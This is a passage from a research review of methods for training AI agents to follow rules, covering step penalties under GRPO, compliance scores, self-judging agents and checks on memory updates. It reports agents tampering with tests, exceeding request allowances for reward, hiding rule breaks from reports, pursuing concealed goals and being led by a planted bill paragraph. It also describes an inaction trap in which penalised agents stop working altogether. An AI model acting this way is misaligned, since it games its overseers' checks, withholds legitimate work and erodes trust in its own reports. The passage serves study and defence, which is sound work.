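Li and Shi illustrate this with four attempts to fix a software bug, all of which fail a hidden test. In the version below, each violation subtracts 1 from the reward. The average reward with the penalty is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

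| Run | Task reward | GRPO signal | Reward with penalty | GRPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the program and runs the tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Edits the program only | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Rewrites the test file | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Deletes a directory | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the penalty, training makes tampering and deletion less likely, even though no run fixed the bug. The size of the penalty doesn't matter in this group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a penalty of 0.01 would give the same training signals. The size matters only when runs also differ in task success, because the size of the penalty relative to the success reward then affects the signals.

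Groups in which every run fails and earns the same reward are common on hard tasks. In a set of four-stage file-handling tasks, they accounted for 65% of the updates in ordinary GRPO. DAPO, a variant that discards groups with uniform rewards and samples more runs, reduced this to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many runs. Scoring the steps reduced it to 8% without extra sampling.

Li and Shi also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on real software bugs, of which it could fix essentially none. When trained on the outcome alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. Another version earned credit for running tests and making edits, and lost reward for repeating a failed command or editing without testing. It reached 6.5 productive actions per attempt in one training run and 11.4 in another. Part of that rise reflects the credit for those actions, but the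 penalised habits also became rarer. The agent still fixed no bugs, so the experiment shows only that scoring individual steps can change behaviour when the outcome gives no signal.

### Fewer destructive commands

In the full method, a fixed program checks each action the agent chooses against the state of the environment. If the action breaks a rule, the penalty applies only to the words the model generated for that action. Ordinary GRPO penalises the whole run, and *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) warns that this can suppress valid steps merely because they occurred in a failed run. Li and Shi also reward actions that meet an outstanding requirement, such as reading a file before changing it. They normalise the task rewards and the step scores separately before adding them, so that neither dominates.

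The first tests used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as "don't repeat a request that was just refused". Agents trained on task success alone solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. With the full method, nearly every run was free of violations and task success stayed high, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

A more realistic test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent runs real commands on a computer set up for each task. The program flagged destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory tree or drop a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward.

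| | Task success only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per run | About 4 | About 13 |

The agent did more work while causing less damage, so it had not just stopped acting. The difference in task success is within the variation between training runs. But the agent fails about nine times in ten, so it seldom gets far enough for a violation to help it finish. The results therefore give little evidence of how much compliance reduces task success, a limitation Li and Shi acknowledge. The count also includes only commands that the program flags as destructive.

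The paper warrants some caution. A coding agent did the planning, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's spoken direction. The chart for the simulated tasks also gives the number of training runs as three in its title but five in its caption.

### The inaction trap

If the penalty is the only reward, the best possible score is zero, and an agent can reach it by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. It is the extreme form of avoidance, in which the agent gives up the whole task along with the forbidden action.

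They produced it deliberately in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a mathematical proof. When a model with 30 billion parameters received only a penalty for each faulty step, its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. With added credit for progress, one of three runs solved everything, but the other two still collapsed. The agent kept working under all the rewards that had no penalty.

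Faulty steps are a normal part of looking for a proof, so this penalty discouraged honest attempts. Rules can have the same effect in customer service. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, generic rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop making risky calls after a handful of updates. Rules that Li and Shi took from the airline's own policy, and faded out early in training, didn't cause this collapse, but they didn't help either. The average training reward rose to 0.35 with rules about what the policy permits and to 0.50 with task success alone.

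From these experiments, Li and Shi draw four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can recognise. A penalty for lack of progress is cheapest to avoid by taking no steps.
2. Keep task success as the main reward, and never train on the penalty alone.
3. Give credit for the compliant action as well as a penalty for the forbidden one.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the compliant action during training, and use a target that it cannot fake.

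Requiring a specific action excludes many omissions, such as a missing receipt. Even if the receipt had a deadline, the program would still have to attribute the omission to one of the earlier actions.

The weakness of learning from verdicts alone is that it needs compliant examples. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access list and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the tool reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access list, even when its instructions contained the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with zero success because there was no compliant run to reinforce. A single demonstration, generated from the rule by a script, led to perfect success on new tasks.

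For this reason, the full method begins with a few scripted compliant runs. On the simulated tasks, training with the penalty but without these runs or the credit didn't reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. The scripted runs don't require human labels, but someone has to write a program that produces them. The near-perfect results on the simulated tasks therefore depend on demonstrations as well as on the checker.

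### Partial credit for following a procedure

A checker can also score how much of a procedure the agent followed. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in a first-order temporal logic and give each a weight. A run's compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

Suppose the bank has three rules. A payment must follow a confirmation (weight 4), the agent must open the bill exactly once (weight 3), and the payment's subject line must match the bill (weight 1). Elkoussy and Perez give these weights to rules about the order of calls, the number of calls and exact arguments, respectively.

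| Run | Violated weight | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all three rules | 0 of 8 | 1.000 |
| Gets the subject line wrong | 1 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Opens the bill twice and gets the subject line wrong | 4 of 8 | 0.500 |
| Pays without confirmation | 4 of 8 | 0.500 |

The score lets GRPO compare answers even when every answer in a group is wrong, but it also counts two clerical slips the same as an unconfirmed payment. If the bank added eight more rules of weight 1 and the agent obeyed them all, a run with the unconfirmed payment would score 0.75, though the violation would be just as serious. A developer can avoid this by making the serious rule a separate condition that no other rule can offset, as Yu did in Policy-Verified Self-Training by disqualifying every run with a violation.

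Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B on 300 short tasks from 15 patterns. Each task required three to eight calls to arithmetic tools with neutral names such as "tool_a", and in many of them the result of one call determined which tool came next. For each task, the model made 16 attempts, and each attempt earned

R = 0.5·C + 0.25·(answer correctness) + 0.25·e^(−d)

A wrong answer in the right format received 0.1 for correctness. The distance d counts the edits needed to turn the agent's trace into the reference trace. A missing, extra or different call adds 1 to d, and a call to the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

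On 39 tasks from two patterns left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, and average compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. The number of tool calls hardly changed, so the agent didn't improve its score by doing less. On another 39 tasks, which used familiar patterns with new tool names such as "verify_checksum", accuracy rose by the same amount, 38.5 points. The agent had evidently learned something about carrying out procedures, beyond the names of the tools.

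The compliance score made up half of the reward, and correct answers and closeness to the reference trace made up the other half. Because the comparison is between the trained model and the untrained one, it is unclear how much the compliance score contributed. Training also lowered accuracy on seven tasks with nested loops, from six correct to one. Elkoussy and Perez consider the earlier successes nearly meaningless, because the short traces happened to satisfy the rules without carrying out the loops.

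A larger obstacle to using the method elsewhere is that its rules come from a program that can already do the task. For each task, the program computes the correct solution, records its trace, and converts that trace into rules about order, counts and arguments. This needs no human labels, but a bank's written policy comes with no such program, and many different runs may comply with it.

In these tasks, the agent gets the right answer by following the procedure, so the rewards for compliance and correctness mostly encourage the same behaviour. A penalty is harder to design well when breaking the rule helps the agent do more of what the user asked for.

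### When breaking the rule pays

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks in which an agent can increase its reward by violating its instructions. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs either locally or by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit the number of requests, but the service accepts more. The reward accurately measures finished work, so an agent that exceeds the limit finishes more work and receives a higher reward.

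Shen accepts a task only if some compliant run reaches the goal and the best violating run earns more than any compliant run. To show that the second condition holds, a program calculates a ceiling on what compliant runs can earn, then carries out a violating run that exceeds it, using the same tools as the agent. Shen calls a run that breaks a rule and earns more than this ceiling a "profitable violation".

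The training reward is

R = (task reward) − λ·I

where I is 1 if the history contains any violation and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. Repairing the damage later doesn't remove the penalty. Further violations after the first one cost nothing extra, unlike in Li and Shi's method, where every forbidden action has its own penalty.

Shen used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on task reward alone and the other with the penalty. The instructions stated the allowance throughout. In the test, each copy attempted 24 tasks twice under a restricted allowance and twice under an expanded one that made the extra requests legitimate.

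| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violations, restricted | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed without a violation, restricted | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, restricted (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, expanded (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Every version reached the minimum goal in all 48 restricted attempts, so testing only for success would have missed the violations. When the methods are judged by work done, training on task reward looks best under both allowances.

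The penalised agent kept using the outside service. Under the expanded allowance, it used more requests than the restricted allowance permits, while staying within the expanded limit, in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 68.8% before training. On one task, it sent 9 requests under the restricted allowance and 17 under the expanded one, and its work score rose from 0.708 to 1.000. Yu's trained agent lost this distinction between permitted and prohibited actions when it stopped creating calendar events. The difference may be because Shen's agent practised on tasks where compliant work earned reward, but no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

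Training on task reward also introduced new violations. On nine tasks where the untrained model broke no rules in 36 attempts, the trained model broke a rule in 32 of 36.

The agent did less work where the score was easier to fake. In a software-repair task, the reward depended on a test report, and the agent could submit an outdated report or change the checks. After training on task reward, the agent broke the rules in all 48 restricted attempts and completed about 7% of the repair work. Another copy, trained with the penalty, broke no rules in 48 attempts and completed 81% of the work.

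### Rare temptations and later repairs

Most of a deployed agent's work probably offers no reward for breaking a rule. To test whether this reduces violations, Shen trained an agent without a penalty on a mixture in which 25% of the runs came from conflict tasks and the rest had the expanded allowance. After the same amount of training, this agent committed profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained only on conflict tasks.

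The advantage disappeared with more training. After 128 updates, the agent trained on the 25% mixture committed profitable violations in 47 of 48 attempts (97.9%). It performed perfectly under the expanded allowance. The ordinary tasks seem to have slowed the learning of violations but not prevented it, probably because none of them penalised exceeding an allowance.

Shen also tested the trained agents on rules they had not seen in training. In these tasks, the agent prepares a product for release, and the owner changes the validation rule after the product has passed. The agent must obtain a new report, and later a new approval, before publishing. The agent trained with the penalty on resource allowances did this correctly in 89.1% of 64 attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone.

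The untrained model, however, scored 67.2%. The 36-point difference between the penalised agent and the agent trained only on the task therefore combines a 22-point improvement over the untrained model with a 14-point decline that task-only training caused and the penalty prevented. When the tasks also included permissions that the owner withdrew and later restored, the penalised agent succeeded in 56.3% of attempts and the untrained model in 42.2%.

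Transfer from the software-repair task to a budgeting task was weaker. The penalised agent broke a rule in 27 of 48 budgeting attempts, compared with 29 for the untrained model and 36 for the agent trained on task reward. All of these comparisons use one trained model per condition, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to violate rules was only partly effective. Shen took an agent already trained on task reward and continued its training with and without the penalty. The agent broke the allowance in 44 of 48 attempts with task reward alone and in 34 (70.8%) with the penalty. Training with the penalty from the beginning had left violations in only 8.3% of attempts, but the training length and test tasks were different.

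This may be partly because GRPO learns only from differences between runs in a group. If an agent violates a rule in 44 of 48 attempts, a group of eight independent runs has about a 50% chance of containing no compliant run. Every run in such a group receives the same penalty, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, leaving only the differences in task reward. A separate penalty for each violation would still favour the runs with fewer violations. Shen didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, scripted compliant runs could also help repair a trained agent.

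### How large the penalty must be

A penalty changes what the agent should prefer only if it costs more than the violation earns. Let s be the task reward of the best violating run, c the reward of the best compliant run, and g = s − c the gap between them. If the checker makes no errors, the compliant run is better when

c > s − λ, so λ > g

For a gap of 0.3, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. Shen's penalty of 1 covers every gap below 1.

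Shen's checker reads the environment's own record of requests and reports, so it has little room for error. Other checkers have a false alarm rate a and a false pass rate f. Suppose these rates apply equally to the compliant and violating strategies that the agent is choosing between. The compliant run then pays the penalty with probability a, and the violating run pays it with probability 1 − f. On average, the compliant run is better when

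c − λa > s − λ(1 − f)

λ(1 − a − f) > s − c

λJ > g

Here J is again 1 − a − f. When it is positive, the penalty must exceed g/J. For a gap of 0.3:

| False alarm rate | False pass rate | J | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.10 | 3.00 |

The partial score from the banking example would be too weak even without errors. Paying without confirmation lowers C by 0.5, and C makes up half of the reward in Elkoussy and Perez's formula. The violation therefore lowers the reward by 0.25, which is less than a gap of 0.3.

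A very large penalty can make doing nothing better than attempting the task, since an idle run receives zero reward. Suppose that early in training an attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the checker flags half of all attempts. The average reward for an attempt is then 0.2 − 0.5λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 0.4. With a J of 0.5, deterring the violation requires a λ above 0.6, so at this stage no penalty can deter the violation and still leave attempting the task better than idling. Once the agent succeeds in 70% of attempts and the checker flags 10%, λ can be as high as 7 before idling becomes better.

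GRPO's scaling adds to the problem. In the earlier group of clean, mixed, robbed and idle banking runs, a penalty of 10 gives rewards of 1, −9, −10 and 0. After normalisation, the clean run gets a signal of about +1.1 and the idle run about +0.9, so training encourages doing nothing almost as strongly as paying the bill correctly.

One response is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves. Shen's results suggest that the agent may then learn violations that increase its reward early in training and keep many of them. Starting with scripted compliant runs avoids this risk by making early attempts more successful.

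Some methods adjust the penalty automatically. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, raises the penalty's weight while the average safety cost is above a chosen limit, so the developer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty should be. Automatic adjustment doesn't guarantee a safe agent. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) describes a clinical agent trained with a similar method, in which the weight was capped at 6 to keep training stable. The agent still missed 82.1% of the referrals its patients needed, compared with 83.6% for an agent trained with ordinary GRPO.

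A penalty can't deter a violation that the checker never detects, whether its weight is fixed or adjustable. If the checker passes a violation as often as it passes compliant runs, J is zero for that violation, so λJ is zero for any λ and can't offset the 0.3 advantage of cheating. If the checker always passes the violation and also wrongly flags 5% of compliant runs, J is −0.05. A penalty of 1 then raises the advantage of cheating from 0.3 to 0.35, and a penalty of 10 raises it to 0.8.

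The checker's average J can hide this. Suppose a compliant payment earns 0.7, a violation that the checker always catches earns 1.0, and one that it never catches earns 0.9. With a penalty of 1 and no false alarms, the rewards become 0.7, 0 and 0.9. The penalty removes the incentive for the first violation, but the agent now earns most from the undetected one. An automatically adjusted penalty wouldn't increase in response, because the undetected violation adds nothing to the measured cost.

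## Experiments in which the model judges its own work

A fixed program can't easily check some requirements, such as "Tell the recipient only what they need to know." A language model can at least read and apply them. Using the agent's own model as the judge avoids the need for a separate one, and it might work even on runs where the agent went wrong, because recognising a breach may be easier than avoiding one.

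Most of the evidence for learning from self-judgement comes from mathematics, where researchers have correct answers to compare with. The evidence on agents and rules is thinner and less favourable. The label "self-improvement" does not always mean that the model judges its own work. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to loops in which an outside verifier or a teacher model supplies the verdicts.

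### What a model gains by checking itself

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain from its own verdicts. Model f answers each question many times, model g scores the answers, and a filter drops those with low scores. Let U(f) be the average true quality of all f's answers, and U(f | g) the average among those that remain. The generation-verification gap is

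gap(f, g) = U(f | g) − U(f)

In self-judgement, f and g are the same model. (The full definition also lets g's scores weight the answers instead of dropping some.)

When answers are only good or bad, the gap follows from J, the index that combines a checker's two error rates. If p is the share of bad answers and q is the share of all answers that the judge passes, then

gap = p(1 − p)J / q

In the earlier rejection-sampling example, 37% of runs violated a rule, J was 0.85, and the checker passed about 64% of runs. The gap is therefore 31 percentage points. If a judge passes everything, both J and the gap are zero. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement.

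They sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models, none newer than 2024. In mathematics, filtering gained the smallest models almost nothing, even though they got some answers right. When the judge reasoned first and then gave a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training. On other tasks, size mattered less predictably:

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia answers correct | Gap, points | Sudoku puzzles correct | Gap, points |
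|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking a completed Sudoku takes far less work than solving one, but only the largest models could take advantage of this. A requirement that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be hard for a given model to check. Current models are much stronger, so the sizes in the table no longer indicate how large a model must be to have this ability.

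In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) later fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The apparent conflict with the trivia result probably arises because the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests, whereas the model produced its own in the trivia test. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can easily reject "London" when someone else suggests it, but would be less likely to reject it if it had given that answer itself.

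When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Nobody has tested whether the same happens with rules. If it does, an agent retrained on a lower payment limit might keep to the new limit but still approve runs that exceed it.

Song and colleagues found that repeating the process brought little further gain, and that the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance of at least one correct answer among many attempts fell, possibly because the model couldn't recognise rare correct answers and filtered them out. An agent might lose rare compliant runs in the same way, such as the one where it asks the account holder for the missing account number.

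### Rewarding agreement

A model can also supply its own reward without explicitly judging its answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched it and 0 to the rest.

At its best, the trained model scored about twice as high as the original model on three held-out competition tests. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. On the hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

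On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. On an easier training set, the collapse came after more than two passes through the data.

Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

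- Stopping early worked, but finding the right moment took a small set of problems with known answers.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems kept performance up for three passes. Choosing those problems by how often the attempts agreed required no known answers.
- Taking the majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model kept training stable, with about the same performance.

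Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge is the most relevant change for agents that judge their own work. In the ordinary version, each update changed both the model and its judge, so the model could get more reward by making the judge less accurate. A frozen judge still makes mistakes, but training can't introduce new ones.

Majority voting transfers poorly to safety rules. It works in mathematics because correct attempts tend to reach the same answer while wrong answers differ from one another, but many attempts can violate a safety rule in the same way. If 20 of 32 attempts pay the stranger, majority voting treats that payment as correct and training reinforces it.

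### Agents grading their own actions

Agents tend to overrate their finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini's average estimate of its chance of having completed a task was 77%, but its actual success rate was 22%. Agents tended to give the most realistic estimates when asked to look for bugs, though these were still too high.

Part of this leniency depends on where the work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, models rated code patches that a test suite had already classified as working or failing. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. The score was 0.99 when the model saw the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch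 in the same response. Ratings rose mainly for patches that failed.

Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, and letting it reason more did not consistently help. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had apparently sent the document itself.

A developer who tests the self-judge on stored examples could easily miss this problem, because the judge would look more reliable than it is on its own runs. For patches from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the prompt presented them as the judge's own.

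*Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which models corrected errors in text from elsewhere but missed identical errors in their own output. The "blind spot rate" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length before answering.

Stronger models aren't necessarily better at finding their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that the mistakes a strong model still makes are harder to fix. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that in mathematics, filtering answers with the same judge helped less when the answers came from a stronger model.

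Using another model as the judge avoids some of these failures. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared an agent's own verdicts with those of a separate judge. On a task where the transcript didn't show whether the work had improved, the judge accepted 40% of the changes that made it worse. On another task, the requirements were visible in the result, and a short program could have checked them. For example, a web page had to have an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge no longer made these mistakes, but the agent still accepted everything.

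A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it receives. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a judge based on GPT-5.2 that receives the full list of actions, task-specific criteria and the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It wrongly passed 1% to 8% of the runs that human labels marked as failed, compared with over 30% for earlier model judges. These labels covered how well agents did their tasks, not whether they followed a written policy. In the VIGIL tests, which did cover policies, the model judge missed a third of the violations.

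### Training a model to report its own breaches

Another option is to have the agent admit a breach instead of grading the whole run, but models seldom admit breaches without special training. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The tasks tempted the models to follow a planted hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a user's age or other personal attribute. GPT-5 then read each session and decided which ones should have been reported.

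When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases GPT-5 had flagged. When the instructions tied the models' evaluation to using the reporting tool, the number of reports rose to 147% of the number of flagged cases, and many of these reports were about sessions GPT-5 considered clean. Because the reference labels also come from a model, both figures measure disagreement with GPT-5 rather than actual error.

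Golchin and Wetter also state that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. In one of their examples, however, a model reported a high-severity case but called it low severity. The claim therefore seems to mean that the models never rated misbehaviour as high severity. Such low ratings would still mislead a monitor that reads the serious reports first.

Training can change this considerably. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. Programs and other models produced the data, so nobody had to label individual runs.

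The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret second goal, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model admitted it so reliably that its answers identified the runs with a secret goal with an F1 score of 0.98, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. However, it still pursued the secret goals as often as before training.

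This test is easier in one respect than judging compliance, because the secret goal was written in the model's instructions and the model only had to disclose it. An agent that breaks a rule through a misunderstanding has no such text to disclose. Asking the model whether its behaviour was harmful, which requires judgement, worked less well than asking it directly about a secret goal.

In OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions", Joglekar and colleagues trained a model to write a separate report after its main answer and rewarded that report only for honesty. Separating the two rewards matters because a model that lost task reward by admitting a violation would learn to conceal it. Assigning the honesty reward still requires a checker to determine whether the confession is true.

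In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model filled in a structured record alongside its ordinary answer about a pending tool call, and the record repeated the account in the prose. Such a record is still the agent's own account even if a program can parse it, so asking for a more formal report in the same response is not a substitute for training on programmatic checks of execution traces.

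An agent trained to report on itself has one advantage over an outside judge, since it may have information that isn't in the log. Golchin and Wetter cite work in which agents learned to call a tool named "report_scheming", which reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

### When the actor and the judge share a mistake

If an agent breaks a rule because it misread the rule, the same model is likely to misread it again when judging. Average accuracy hides this risk, which is the main one in self-judgement, so the judge's error rate on the runs where the agent was wrong is the figure that matters.

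Suppose 20 of 100 runs violate a rule. In 10 of them the agent misread the rule, and in the other 10 it understood the rule but made a mistake in following it. Two judges each assess about 90 of the 100 runs correctly. The first makes random errors on a tenth of the compliant runs and a tenth of the violating runs. The second misreads the rule the same way the agent did, so it passes the 10 violations caused by that misreading and judges every other run correctly.

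| | Random errors | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Compliant runs kept, of 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Violating runs kept, of 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Violations among kept runs | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| The same after a second round | 0.3% | 11.1% |

The last row again assumes that the next version of the agent reproduces the proportions in the kept set. The second round doesn't remove a shared misreading, because the error is systematic. Here it comes from the same model that training is supposed to correct.

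In practice, the overlap is probably partial, and the policy ambiguities that Yu and colleagues found suggest where to expect it. For example, an agent that takes one "yes" from a customer to cover several changes will make all of them, and the same model, as judge, will probably approve the run.

In many breaches, the agent has read the rule correctly. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, and a program scored the violations. In one version, the rule appeared in an internal document. A separate model reviewed 98 violations from that version and classified 87 as cases where the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal, and they often left it out of their final reports.

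An agent that knowingly breaks a rule and excuses the breach has the information it needs to report it, so trained self-reports are more promising here than when an agent misunderstands a rule. But the agent may accept the same excuse again when it judges its own work. This problem barely exists in mathematics, where a wrong answer doesn't help the user and a model has no reason to excuse it.

None of these experiments trained an agent on its own judgments of whether it had followed the rules and then used an independent checker to count its violations. The gains from self-training in mathematics therefore don't show that the same method would make an agent follow rules.

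### Reducing the overlap

Defenders of model judges can reply that the judge doesn't have to be so close to the actor. It can read the trace in a fresh conversation or be a different model, and a program can handle any check that code can decide.

Having the model judge the trace in a fresh conversation removes the bias that comes from seeing an action as its own, and requires little beyond reading the trace again. But the model's weights are unchanged, so if it misunderstood the rule when it acted, it will probably misunderstand it when judging.

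A different model can catch the misread violations if it interprets the rule differently. In the example above, a second judge that missed a tenth of violations at random would miss about one of the 10. However, two models trained on similar data may misread the rule in the same way, and *Self-Attribution Bias* cites evidence that judges favour the output of related models. Developers can test for this by giving the proposed judge runs in which a program or a person has confirmed a violation and counting how many it passes. The runs should come from the current agent, because another agent's violations may be easier to recognise.

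Even a single model makes partly different errors when questioned in different ways. In one test by Song and colleagues, three methods of asking Qwen-2 72B for a verdict each gained 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.7 points. Requiring every judge to agree also rejects more good runs, which can encourage avoidance in an agent during training.

A program completely removes the overlap for the part of a rule it can decide. In the banking example, it can check whether the recipient's account number came from the account holder or from the bill. The remaining question is whether "pay this bill" authorises a payment to the company named on the bill. A model can answer that from the policy and the account holder's message, without reading text an attacker may have planted.

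## Experiments that check changes to memory, skills and rules

An agent can change its behaviour without changing its weights by saving notes about past tasks, writing new skills or code, or revising the rules it works under, then loading these in later runs. This is cheaper than training, and a developer can read the changes and undo them. But wrongly approving a change is riskier than wrongly approving one of the many runs in a training set, because the change affects every later run that loads it.

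Checking traces one at a time can miss such a change. Suppose the banking agent reads the planted paragraph in the bill and saves a note that the account holder trusts the account ending 1212. That run contains no payment, so the checker reports no violation. In a later run, the agent pays the account because of the note. A gate that accepts only payees from the user's own messages would block the payment, unless the agent could also edit the gate's list of approved payees. The developer therefore has to check the change itself before it takes effect, for example by running the agent on the same tasks with and without it.

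### Updates that earn the same score

Agents that keep notes or skills often decide what to keep by looking at task results. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies updates that such a check cannot tell apart. One example comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles with a visible reward for the task and a hidden score for safety. The agent has to reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four candidate programs each earn a visible reward of 50 in five moves, but two have a hidden score of 50 and the other two have a hidden score of 0. A checker that reads only the reward and the number of moves must give all four the same verdict, whatever its threshold.

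This also happens with notes in ordinary language. Duan and colleagues generated pairs of notes for customer-service agents, with the two notes in each pair differing in one condition, such as a step required before a tool call. Of 168 pairs with identical task scores, 28 differed on a programmatic safety check.

Their method looks for such a twin before it accepts an update:

1. A program creates variants of the proposed update and runs each one from a copy of the agent's current state on a fixed set of tasks.
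2. It keeps the variants that give the existing checker exactly the same inputs as the proposal, and picks the one whose trace looks most different.
3. A language model reads both traces and scores how risky the proposal is compared with the variant. It does this twice, with the traces in either order, and the program averages the scores.
4. The program accepts the proposal, rejects it or abstains. Abstaining leaves the agent unchanged, and the program also abstains if it finds no suitable variant.

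Building the variant requires no safety labels, but on the grid tasks the thresholds in the last step come from 250 labelled cases. The comparison is made by a model rather than a fixed program, although that model need not be the agent's own.

Duan and colleagues used AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for code patches, to measure how well the judge separated harmful updates from safe ones. Comparison raised the average AUC across nine judge models from 0.762 to 0.940 on the grid tasks and from 0.681 to 0.826 on the customer-service tasks. Much of the gain on the grid tasks came from weaker judges. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.493 to 0.925, while Claude Opus 5 started at 0.994 and rose only to 0.996. On the customer-service tasks, strong judges improved too. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.752 to 0.940.

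At one fixed threshold on the grid tasks, the method accepted 226 of 260 safe updates and 10 of 186 harmful ones. That is a false alarm rate of 13% and a false pass rate of 5%, so J is about 0.82.

The customer-service figure comes from a test in which the judge compared each candidate with a run that used no note and had already passed the safety check. In normal use, the variant could be just as unsafe as the proposal, and the comparison would then provide little information. Duan and colleagues say that a preference for one update does not certify either as safe.

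Duan and colleagues also used the grid tasks to test repeated updating. They took 464 starting programs through ten rounds, with each accepted update becoming the starting point for the next. They switched off monitoring and rollback, so the results measure only the decision to accept an update.

| Check before an update | Accepted a harmful update | Fell below the starting safety score at some point | Below it at the end |
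|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checker | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Four model critics that see only the proposal | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| Comparison with a variant | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

The comparison accepted 89.58% of the safe updates it was offered, so the agent lost about one useful change in ten.

The benefit was much smaller when customer-service agents used the selected notes in new conversations. Violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. When two notes led to different safety outcomes, the method had picked the safer one in 16 of 24 cases. Choosing at random would do at least that well about one time in 13.

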